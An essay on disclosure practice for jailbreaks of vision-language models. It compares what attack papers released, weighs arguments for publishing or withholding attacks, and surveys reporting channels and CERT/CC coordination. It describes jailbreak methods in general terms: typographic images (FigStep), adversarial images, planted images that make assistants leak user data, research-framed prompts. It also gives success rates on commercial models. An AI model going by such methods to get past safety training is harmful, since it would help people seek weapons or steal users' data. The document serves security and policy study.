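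A third of the pairs came from BLIP-2, whose replies never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that its Q-Former may protect it by condensing the image. Results from 2023 make that doubtful, because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also have a Q-Former, and Qi and colleagues' images worked on both at the same pixel budget. Liu and Lao also consider that BLIP-2 may have been a poor match for the AnyAttack step.

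### Eight release decisions

The next table compares what eight papers made public. Owiredu-Ashley and Schwarz used only text in their studies, but they explain their decisions in more detail than most researchers who work on images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) is an experiment on published image attacks.

A dash means there is no known statement on the point. It doesn't mean that a team kept something secret or told nobody, since researchers can write to a developer without mentioning it in print.

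| Paper | Code | Attack inputs | Test data | Redactions | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Public | Users can compute them with the code | 40 instructions, public | Insulted groups and most toxic replies | — |
| Gong and colleagues (FigStep) | Public | Users can make them with the code | 500 questions, public | — | — |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Training code and 18 new models, public | — | — | Some replies shortened for length | — |
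| *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* | Public | — | Requests from a public benchmark | Example replies shortened | Told affected providers before publication |
| Liu and Lao | Public | 21 universal images and 147 altered photographs, public | 6,615 pairs of replies with scores, public | — | Contacted no frontier provider |
| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | — | A selection, with controlled access | Requests from a public benchmark; scores public | Harmful replies left out, text in one figure blurred | — |
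| Owiredu-Ashley | Public | Successful prompts withheld, available to researchers on request | Logs and scores, public | Two of the five harmful goals | Notified no company |
| Schwarz | — | Edited prompts public, full versions restricted | Scoring rules and summary results, public | Sensitive technical details | Contacted affected providers |

Qi and colleagues state a commitment to "responsible disclosure", by which they mean discussing possible defences such as image cleaning. Security researchers usually use the phrase to mean telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it. The team removed most of the toxic text to make the paper less offensive, but anyone could still produce such text with the public code.

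The code matters less for FigStep, because the attack consists of writing text into a picture and the published description is enough to repeat it. The paper also describes variants meant to get past software that detects text in images. Gong and colleagues present FigStep as a "probe" that developers can use to build better safety training, and they call it dangerous and irresponsible to release models without such training for images.

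The FigStep team also tested two commercial models. On OpenAI's GPT-4V, harmful questions worked 18% of the time without the attack, 34% with FigStep and 70% with a version that splits the text across several pictures. On GPT-4o the rates were 28%, 48% and 62%. The paper does not state whether the team told OpenAI. This omission matters more than it does for MiniGPT-4, because OpenAI could have changed its service for every user at once.

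Schaeffer and colleagues released 18 new VLMs for researchers to attack, along with their results. They made the models by combining six language models with three choices of image encoder. Like the 2023 models, these had no safety training on images. Researchers had previously relied on a few VLMs with older language models, so the release gave them a wider range of models to test.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* has public code and covers six recent models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. According to its impact statement, the team informed the affected providers before publication. Advance notice is only part of coordinated disclosure, in which publication also waits for a fix or an agreed delay. A provider may still have had no fix ready when the code came out.

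Liu and Lao gave the fullest defence of releasing everything. Their main result is negative, and they argue that outsiders could not verify or refute it without the images and replies. They consider the risk of misuse low because the attack rarely produces the chosen phrase, and they cite public benchmarks as precedents. The release includes a free web demo that adds the attack to any photograph a visitor uploads. They contacted no frontier provider because the image had failed against GPT-4o, but they tried only one image once, which is weak grounds for the decision. They say that evidence of transfer would change it. The paper's ethics section does not mention notifying the developers of the four open-weight models they tested the attack on.

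### Papers that held material back

Owiredu-Ashley tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, and four ended in a jailbreak. The paper describes the general approaches that worked, such as presenting a request as academic research, but omits the exact prompts. Owiredu-Ashley reasoned that publishing them could help attackers without adding much for other researchers, who can ask for them directly. The paper also omits two of the five harmful goals, and only verified safety researchers can request summaries of them.

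No company received notice before publication, because Owiredu-Ashley judged that the approaches were already well known and revealed no new technical flaw. The companies could read about the weakness but did not receive an advance copy of the prompts that exploited it.

The paper withholds its original prompts but lists the fine-tuned attacker model among its releases, and someone with that model could generate new prompts of the same kind. Withholding the originals also makes the results harder to check. Each combination of goal and chatbot had just one conversation, so an outsider would need the original prompt to test whether a jailbreak was a fluke.

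Schwarz went further in separating what the public could see from what companies and reviewers could see. The study describes 41 ways in which a chatbot can turn harmless-looking text into harmful output. The public material contains the test procedure, edited prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Where a chatbot had written nearly working malicious code, Schwarz replaced commands, file locations and credentials with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. Readers can see how the failure developed without getting a usable program.

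Schwarz offers the restricted set, which holds the full transcripts, to peer reviewers under confidentiality and to the affected companies so they can reproduce and fix the problems. Neither group may share it. Both can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the files. Other researchers have no automatic access, so most of the field has to rely on the reviewers' and companies' checks.

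*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* applies a similar split to image attacks. Its public archive contains the judge's scores but no replies, while a separate archive with controlled access holds selected images and the models' exact replies. With the public files, outsiders can redo the statistics but can't check whether the judge scored a given reply correctly. The paper partly makes up for this with its own comparison to human ratings, which the judge matched 80% of the time.

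### Public collections and conference practice

Attackers can find jailbreaks in a shared collection instead of searching through individual papers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a benchmark with a public repository of text attacks. Each entry includes the prompt, the model's reply, a label for whether the attack succeeded, the attack's settings and the number of queries it took. Users can load a set of entries with a single command. The repository includes prompts from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the text attack that Bailey and colleagues tested on LLaVA.

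One of the released prompt sets was made for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5, which the larger LLaVA-1.5 is built on. Some of the prompts may therefore work on LLaVA-1.5 without an image, although visual fine-tuning has changed its weights.

According to the same account, jailbreak researchers have hesitated to publish such material because it could be misused, but the collection can serve as initial training data for models that resist jailbreaks, as earlier collections have. Researchers have also assembled collections of finished image attacks, including VLJailbreakBench and PHANTOM.

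Conferences have accepted papers with public attack code. AAAI published FigStep in 2025 with a link to its code and questions but no statement about notifying model developers, and ICML published *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* in 2026. These cases don't show what the conferences' written rules required or what reviewers asked for in private.

In their ethics sections, Liu and Lao, Owiredu-Ashley, and Schwarz justify releasing or withholding attacks by citing the risk of misuse, earlier publications and the needs of other researchers. None cites a conference rule as the reason. Schwarz's arrangement does suggest a role for conferences, since confidential review lets someone outside the team examine material that the public can't see.

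### Evidence of harm and benefit

Released attacks have most clearly helped research on defences. ASTRA reused data from an attack study, and VLGuard and AdaShield could measure their defences against FigStep because its method and questions were public. A shared attack can also expose flawed tests, as FigStep did in Guo and colleagues' experiment with a fake defence.

It is harder to establish whether publication made commercial products safer. Newer models may be better at refusing harmful requests written in pictures because developers trained them on attacks like FigStep. But developers could have made such pictures themselves, and higher refusal rates are not evidence of where the training data came from.

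The papers compared here report laboratory tests and document no case in which someone used a released image attack to hurt anyone. That is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a person who jailbreaks a private copy of LLaVA leaves no record with any company. Download counts don't show how often it happens either. People downloaded the *VisInject* dataset about 300 times in its first month, but the counter doesn't record whether they were researchers testing a filter or people looking for a working attack.

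## The argument over publishing before a fix exists

Security researchers usually handle flaws in ordinary software through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish later. They often wait up to 90 days, a limit that Google's Project Zero popularized, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The delay gives the developer time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, but it protects users only if the fix reaches them. A company can protect every visitor to a website at once by changing the site on its own server, and much installed software updates itself over the internet.

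Neither route exists for downloaded copies of MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA, and the developers no longer seem to maintain either model. If a researcher waits 90 days before publishing a jailbreak for either one, the flaw will probably still be there. Some researchers conclude that they should publish at once because waiting achieves nothing, while others would keep part of the material private for good because the flaw will never go away.

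Delaying publication until a fix exists is becoming harder for ordinary software too. Anthropic and about 50 partners used an AI model to find more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month, faster than anyone could verify and fix them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that it is no longer safe to assume that only the finder knows about a flaw. If others are likely to find it soon, delaying publication protects people for less time.

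### Carlini's argument from patchability

Carlini, who led the 2023 study that made VLMs write chosen phrases, argued in *Why I attack* (2024) that the right time to publish depends largely on whether anyone can fix the flaw. His scale runs from patchable flaws, such as a bug in a web server, where a developer's fix stops further exploitation, to unpatchable ones, such as a break in AES, a standard encryption method. Replacing AES would not protect files that attackers had already copied, and people who hadn't heard about the break would keep encrypting new files with it. The less patchable a flaw is, the stronger the case for publishing immediately, perhaps after warning a few high-profile targets.

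Carlini describes how he applied this to his own work. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days because the flaw was in a service the company could change. They usually publish such attacks on other models as soon as they find them. A third flaw could be only partly fixed. Anyone could buy expired web domains that once hosted training images and put malicious pictures there. The researchers warned the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the paper came out. They still published the attack because fixing those datasets would not stop people from building others with the same weakness.

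Carlini's example closest to the VLM problem is Glaze, a tool that adds adversarial noise to artists' pictures to stop people from training AI models on them. An artist can't update a picture that someone else has already downloaded, so an attack on Glaze defeats the protection on every picture posted so far. He and his co-authors sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors, but saw no reason to wait for a fix. Each day of delay would have let more artists post pictures with protection that didn't work.

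Open weights also can't be recalled, but they differ from AES and Glaze in who an attack can hurt. An attack on AES or Glaze puts its users at risk, and they can stop relying on it once they know. If someone jailbreaks a private copy of LLaVA to get help with a crime, the victim may never have heard of LLaVA and can't act on a published warning. Carlini's reasoning fits planted images better, such as the ones that made LLaVA leak its user's text, because the victim is the user, who can switch to another model.

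He also writes that an unpatchable flaw has already done nearly all the damage it can, but that is true only if attackers already know how to exploit it. For example, a thief who copied an encrypted file years ago still can't read it until someone explains how to break the encryption.

One of Carlini's own decisions suggests that, for him, whether to publish depends on what people could do with a warning as well as on whether a developer could supply a fix. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a simple bug in the university's enrolment system that would have let him change the enrolment of any student who visited a web page he controlled. The people who built the system had left, and nobody remained who could fix it. He didn't disclose the flaw publicly for four years, because it was trivial to exploit and would have taken a long time to fix. Publication would not have reduced the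 harm, since students had to use the system and no other university was going to adopt it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. They wrote it after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security to argue for full release. Two master's students at Brown University, for example, published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that such arguments work for software because of facts about software that may not hold for AI.

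Publication helps only attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The people who gain most are therefore in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls into this zone depends on what a team releases. A new idea mostly helps skilled attackers, who can write the code themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and a ready-made tool can help people with almost none.

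How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will now work on it, whether an effective solution exists and how easily that solution can spread. The next table applies the main factors to a typical website flaw and to an adversarial image for a downloaded VLM. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the first case. The second column of answers extends their framework, which they wrote for the misuse of AI research rather than attacks on models.

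| Factor | Flaw in a website | Adversarial image for a downloaded VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often | Yes, with machine-learning skills and a suitable graphics processor |
| Skill needed after publication | Very little, if the exploit code is public | Some with the code, almost none with the finished image |
| Is there a full fix? | Usually, within weeks | No, only defences that lower the success rate |
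| Does the fix reach users? | At once | Only if they install new weights or add a defence |

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI differs from software mainly because its misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change. Software that detects AI-generated speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which could probably make the same discovery without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

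A jailbreak is a weakness in a digital system, so the software comparison works fairly well for a model that a company hosts. A downloaded copy is more like the locks in another of the paper's examples. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of acting irresponsibly.

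Two more of the paper's recommendations apply directly to attacks on VLMs. The first is that researchers should choose the release policy they would want the whole field to follow, rather than excuse a release because another team will soon publish the same thing. The second is that they should judge a line of research by what it may lead to, rather than by the weaknesses of one paper. In 2024 adversarial images almost never transferred between VLMs, but by 2026 some worked on unrelated open models. If a team released an attack in 2024 because its images didn't transfer, later researchers could still have used the same code to make images that did.

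### When a private report misleads users

Another argument for openness is that private reporting can give people false confidence. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay from 2025, makes this case about AI agents, which read web pages or email and act for a user. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in that material to take control of the agent. Companies ask researchers to report successful injections privately and then block the particular prompt, but according to the essay, another working prompt often turns up the same day. The company can still call the flaw fixed, and its customers go on believing that the agent is safe.

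The essay treats this weakness as a drawback of a design choice, because an attacker who takes over an agent can do anything the agent can do. Customers need to see examples of successful attacks to decide how much power to give an agent. The essay still recommends private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a company can correct. It compares individual prompts to malware, which security firms share openly rather than report to Microsoft as a new flaw in Windows.

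This comparison supports less openness than it seems to. As the essay notes, security firms publish the malware's hash, a short fingerprint that lets other firms recognise the file but can't be used to run it. A working prompt or adversarial image, by contrast, gives readers the attack itself. The equivalent of a hash would be a description of the attack or a filter trained to detect it.

The factual premise, that no complete fix is available, is stronger. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced in June 2026 that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of axioms can't capture all of mathematics. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, tested 39 models with jailbreaks, including some that combine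 text and images, and found that none was as safe under attack as in normal use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can make the system perform worse. It recommends that disclosures focus on ways to limit the damage.

Fixing a known jailbreak is still worthwhile. Vassilev proves that some prompt will always get through, but his proof doesn't provide a way to find one. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, so that finding the next attack takes more resources than most attackers have. Delaying publication can help with this if the developer uses the time, but not if no developer is working on the model or if users run copies that never receive the update.

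### The case for holding back

Carlini is right that a temporary delay is pointless when no fix is coming, but it doesn't follow that a researcher should publish everything. The researcher can instead announce the flaw immediately and never release the material that exploits it.

The permanence of released weights is a strong reason to withhold attacks on them. When a company repairs a website, a published exploit for the old version soon loses most of its value, but an adversarial image for the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 will work on every unprotected copy of those weights for as long as people keep them. Delaying publication doesn't help the developer, because nobody can repair those copies, but nobody can withdraw the image either if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

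A finished universal image also lets people without technical skill carry out the attack. They only have to upload the image and type a request, whereas computing one takes hours of processing and some knowledge of machine learning. In the terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, releasing the image means that almost anyone can benefit, not only people who can run research code.

Keeping the attack image private may hinder research very little, because anyone with the model's weights can compute their own, as the team that built the ASTRA defence did. Policymakers can also act on the research without seeing an attack image. For example, Qi and colleagues used their result to caution them against treating RLHF as the standard safety requirement in regulation, because training on text doesn't protect a model that also accepts images.

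The possible harm is also growing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also describe research in which one of them combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Methods that look minor alone can therefore be dangerous in combination, which is a reason for caution about publishing methods as well as finished attacks.

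Three objections weaken this case without defeating it. The first is that, for the 2023 models, a finished attack image adds little to what an attacker could already do. Someone with the weights can probably fine-tune a model's refusals away, and MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna often complied even without an attack. The image would add more if the target were a more capable open model whose refusals were harder to remove.

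Withholding code can also hide errors. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, found misdescribed methods by reading released code. But a team can publish its code and still withhold the finished images.

The last objection is that withholding no longer protects much, because AI can reconstruct what is missing. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a software flaw into a working exploit. Most VLM attack papers give much more, including the objective, the optimisation method and the data. A current coding agent could probably rebuild the attack code from such a paper, though some agents would refuse. It would still need the weights, a suitable processor and several hours for each image. Withholding code after publishing the full method therefore protects less than it did in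 2023, but withholding the finished adversarial images still leaves the attacker some work.

### Three cases

Much of the disagreement comes from treating publication as a single decision. A paper can report a finding (certain images make this model's refusals fail), a method (how to make such images) and a working attack (the images themselves, or a tool that produces them on request). The table shows which of these the arguments best support releasing in each of three situations.

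| Where the flaw is | Finding | Method | Working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university model with no support team | At once | At once in most cases | On request, for researchers |
| A company's product built on that model | After a fix or about 90 days | After a fix or about 90 days | Only for the company and reviewers |
| Closed models as well | Early, if it doesn't reveal the method | After all the affected developers have had time to respond | Only for those developers and reviewers |

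#### A university model with no support team

A vision-language model whose team has moved on resembles the Berkeley enrolment system, because nobody is there to fix the flaw. But two of Carlini's reasons for staying silent don't apply, since people can choose another model and others may still adopt this one. InstructBLIP, for example, still had many downloads long after its release. Publishing the flaw can warn some of those users before they build on the model, which privately notifying the former team would not do.

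Sending the creators a draft is still worthwhile, because it takes a few days and doesn't depend on anyone writing a patch. In 2018, when few people used machine-learning models, Carlini and his colleagues told the people whose models they had attacked, made sure their papers contained no errors, and published without delay.

The method is usually worth publishing too, because it lets others test defences, and attackers with the weights already have other ways around the refusals. The case for publishing would be weaker for a university model with dangerous skills, such as detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens, because even a small increase in the number of people able to jailbreak it could outweigh the benefit to defence research.

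Publishing a finished universal image is harder to justify, because researchers can compute their own or, if they lack the hardware, ask for a copy. Liu and Lao had a better reason than most to release theirs, since outsiders needed the images to check a negative result, but that reason doesn't apply to their web demo.

#### A company's product built on that model

Suppose that a company uses the same weights in a shopping assistant. The model still can't be patched, but the company can patch its product for all its customers at once by adding defences or replacing the model. On Carlini's scale, the researcher should now tell the company and wait before publishing, as Carlini did with OpenAI. The reasoning in the essay on prompt injection would also support a private report if the company had made an architectural mistake, such as letting an assistant that reads strangers' pictures send email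 without asking the user.

A researcher may know of one product built on the base model while dozens of others exist. Withholding a finding about the model to protect one company leaves the others uninformed. Carlini's work on expired domains suggests a compromise in which the researcher warns the affected parties they can identify, gives them a fixed period, and then publishes for everyone else.

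It has been public since 2023 that images can jailbreak LLaVA, so repeating this gives attackers nothing new. Disclosing that a named product runs on LLaVA without protection does need a delay, because it gives attackers a specific target for a known weakness. A new method that gets past the company's defences also needs one. The working attack on the product can stay with the company and any reviewers, since other researchers can study the same weakness on the public weights.

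A deadline matters because the company may do nothing. If a planted image can make the assistant leak customers' messages, those customers can protect themselves by leaving, but only if someone tells them. After about 90 days, the researchers' silence mostly protects the company. Even a company that acts may only partly fix the flaw. The eventual paper should therefore follow CSET's advice and explain what reduces the damage, such as limiting which actions the assistant can take, and shouldn't describe the flaw as solved.

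#### An attack that also works on closed models

Images computed on the 2023 models have rarely worked on leading closed models, but attacks that people can read, such as FigStep, often do. An attack that works on closed models is more dangerous because those models may give more capable help with a crime, but their developers can also respond to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that posting a powerful one openly lets people extract dangerous information before the fix. They want all affected developers to be notified at the same time under a limited embargo, although many developers offer no clear way to report a jailbreak.

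Telling only one developer would be a mistake. Vassilev points out that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system with the same weakness. The embargo also has to be short, because other people may find the same flaw. Carlini and his colleagues found a way to steal part of a language model through its public interface, and they let OpenAI fix the flaw before publishing. The week after they published, another group published the same attack, which it had discovered independently.

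An embargo doesn't protect people who run an open copy of a model, and it keeps them uninformed. With an adversarial image, a researcher can limit this harm by announcing immediately that the open model is vulnerable while withholding the technique that makes the image transfer to closed models. This doesn't work for FigStep, because describing the vulnerability reveals most of the attack. For such attacks, the researcher has to choose between telling everyone and telling only the developers. A short delay is easier to defend when the closed models are more dangerous and their developers have agreed to act.

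After the embargo, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level but keep the full prompts and harmful outputs private. This is more restrictive than usual in VLM research, where teams publish their code. The restriction makes sense for a jailbreak that elicits help with chemical or biological weapons from a leading model, but for milder attacks it would prevent other researchers from checking whether the fix worked.

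### Where the positions agree

Researchers on both sides agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Carlini, the essay on prompt injection, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave all favour telling the developer privately first when it can fix the flaw for its users, and all oppose permanent silence about serious weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the most cautious of the three, object to confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from describing a jailbreak even after a company has fixed it.

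They disagree about whether a jailbreak of a hosted model counts as fixable. According to the essay, prompt injection can't be fixed. Google has taken a similar position, saying that such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply to Google by pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results for FigStep give each side some support. Safety training with images stopped the attack completely in tests on LLaVA-1.5, but the attack still works on a sizeable share of requests with recent models.

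Developers can make a known attack much less reliable without eliminating it, and the value of delaying publication depends on how quickly attackers find a substitute. A 90-day delay protects almost nobody if they find one the same day, but if finding one takes a skilled person several weeks, the delay keeps the attack away from most of the people who would misuse it.

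## How a flaw can be reported, and to whom

A researcher who computes an image that jailbreaks an open-weight VLM may want to report it before publishing. No single organisation can protect every user, because other people have already copied the weights, fine-tuned them and built products on them. But five kinds of recipient could each help.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
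| Original developers | Confirm the flaw, warn users on the model's page, release safer weights | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Hosting platform | Contact the model's owner, restrict or remove the files | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| Makers of derived models | Test their own version and retrain it | The original model and other versions |
| Companies with products built on the model | Add filters, limit what the product can do, change models | Other companies' products |
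| Coordinating body | Notify the others, agree a publication date, publish a warning | The models and products themselves |

### Developers, hosts and companies

For MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, reporting a flaw to the developers mostly means emailing the researchers named on the papers, since neither project seems to have an active maintainer. Salesforce, which released InstructBLIP, has a formal reporting process, but it may not cover the model. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites reports of vulnerabilities in its "site or applications". Jailbreaking InstructBLIP on a private computer does not involve Salesforce's site, and a research model is not clearly one of the company's applications.

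Some current developers are easier to reach. NVIDIA's page for Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL, one of its open-weight VLMs, has a link for reporting security vulnerabilities or "NVIDIA AI Concerns", a category that sounds broad enough to include a jailbreak. On the same page, NVIDIA makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model.

Working out which developer to tell can take some technical knowledge. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-nano-vl-8b-v1* builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 and has its own reporting link. Llama 3.1 accepts only text, so NVIDIA is better placed than Meta to investigate an image attack on the combined model. NVIDIA also packages other developers' VLMs for its customers, and its *Model Cards* list includes versions of Qwen, Gemma, Kimi and Mistral. NVIDIA can't retrain Qwen for Alibaba, but it could add a warning or a filter to its own package.

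Hugging Face hosts many of these models, but its most visible reporting button is a poor choice for an unpublished attack because it opens a public discussion on the model's repository (*Moderation*), where attackers could read the details. The company also gives an email address for security concerns in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and runs a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. A private email is the safer way to ask for help contacting a model's owner.

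Hugging Face can act against material it hosts. In one case, a staff member, no-mad, posted a public notice titled *Illegal or restricted content*, which told the owner of an online demo that the company had flagged it after a private report. The company would reinstate the page only after the owner added guardrails or removed the offending content. That case involved content in a gallery, not a model with weak refusals.

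Removing a model's files has less effect, because users can upload them elsewhere. When the hosting site Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, users copied thousands of these models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removing an old research VLM would also make defence research harder. A warning on the model's page would probably do more good than removing it.

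Companies that use the model are the hardest recipients to find, since anyone can download the weights without telling the developer. Even if a researcher identifies such a company, it may not accept this kind of report.

### What companies count as a flaw

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply large general-purpose models, only 8% lacked a channel.

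A channel for security reports doesn't necessarily accept jailbreaks. The table shows how often the policies listed certain AI flaws as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | Listed as in scope | Listed as out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |

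An adversarial image can fit any row of this table. If it makes a model answer its own user's harmful request, most of the companies that mention jailbreaks would reject the report. If someone plants the image on a web page and it makes an assistant leak a visitor's messages, the attack exposes another person's data, and every company that mentioned the subject accepted reports of that kind. A researcher should therefore test what the image can do in the actual product and report that effect as well as the model's failure to refuse.

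Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI excludes issues that it can't fix directly.

The objection about reproduction is weaker for an open-weight model, because the researcher can send the image with the exact version of the weights and the generation settings, and the recipient can run the same test. The objection about the user's own session applies when users jailbreak a chatbot themselves, but not when someone else plants an image. It also leaves out the possible victims of a crime that the chatbot helps to plan.

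### When the attack also works on closed models

If an attack image also works on closed models, the researcher has more developers to notify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the reporting process partly from experience. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

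SpaceXAI gives researchers an email address for reporting safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could flag a bad answer but could not explain the method behind it or check whether anyone had acted on the report. Private reports of new attacks would still help engineers working on a full solution, even if it takes years.

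OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. The companies grade severity themselves, using criteria researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives the companies an incentive to grade low, because admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. They also suggest that some developers ignore reports for fear that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence.

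The agreements leave it unclear whether participants may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's models. If the attack was first found on an open-weight model, signing could limit the researcher's freedom to warn that model's users. It's safer to notify the open model's developers before joining a closed developer's programme.

Anthropic has a less restrictive programme for reporting jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. It requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other developers, and may publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure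 explains why the programme is more open than Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks.

They want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers notify governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house with four tasks:

- It would take reports from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
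- It would grade every report by the same standard, with help from outside specialists.
- It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies together, then coordinate the fixes and a limited embargo.
- Once the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

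This would solve several problems for a researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots. It would do less for people who run downloaded copies of open-weight models, because they would also need a public warning that explains how to reduce the risk. Identity checks make sense for reports about weapons, but they could deter people who would report milder flaws only anonymously.

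### Coordination through CERT/CC

The proposed clearing house resembles the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two text attacks that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording.

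When two people found jailbreaks that concerned seven companies, CERT/CC contacted the companies for them. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

The note reports that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but it prints a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, but the note deals with their online services and gives no advice to people who run downloaded copies.

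A flaw in ordinary code is easier to describe and act on, as a later case involving open models shows. In some versions of Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models, a malicious repository could save code on a user's computer before the user had agreed to trust it. The CERT Coordination Center notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 and published a vulnerability note, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), four weeks later, although the company had supplied neither a statement nor a patch. The note listed the affected versions and the function to avoid, so users could still protect themselves.

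That flaw also received a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. This shared identifier helps companies check whether their products contain the flaw. The jailbreak note lists no CVE number. It's harder to define which copies of a model an adversarial image affects, because fine-tuning can weaken the attack without stopping it, and the same image may work on one request and fail on the next.

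In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. They saw no clear line of communication between the academics who studied such flaws and the people who ran the affected systems, and thought CVE numbers might help create one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) identified only two machine-learning flaws in the CVE catalogue and proposed a separate disclosure process for flaws in models, based on the one for software.

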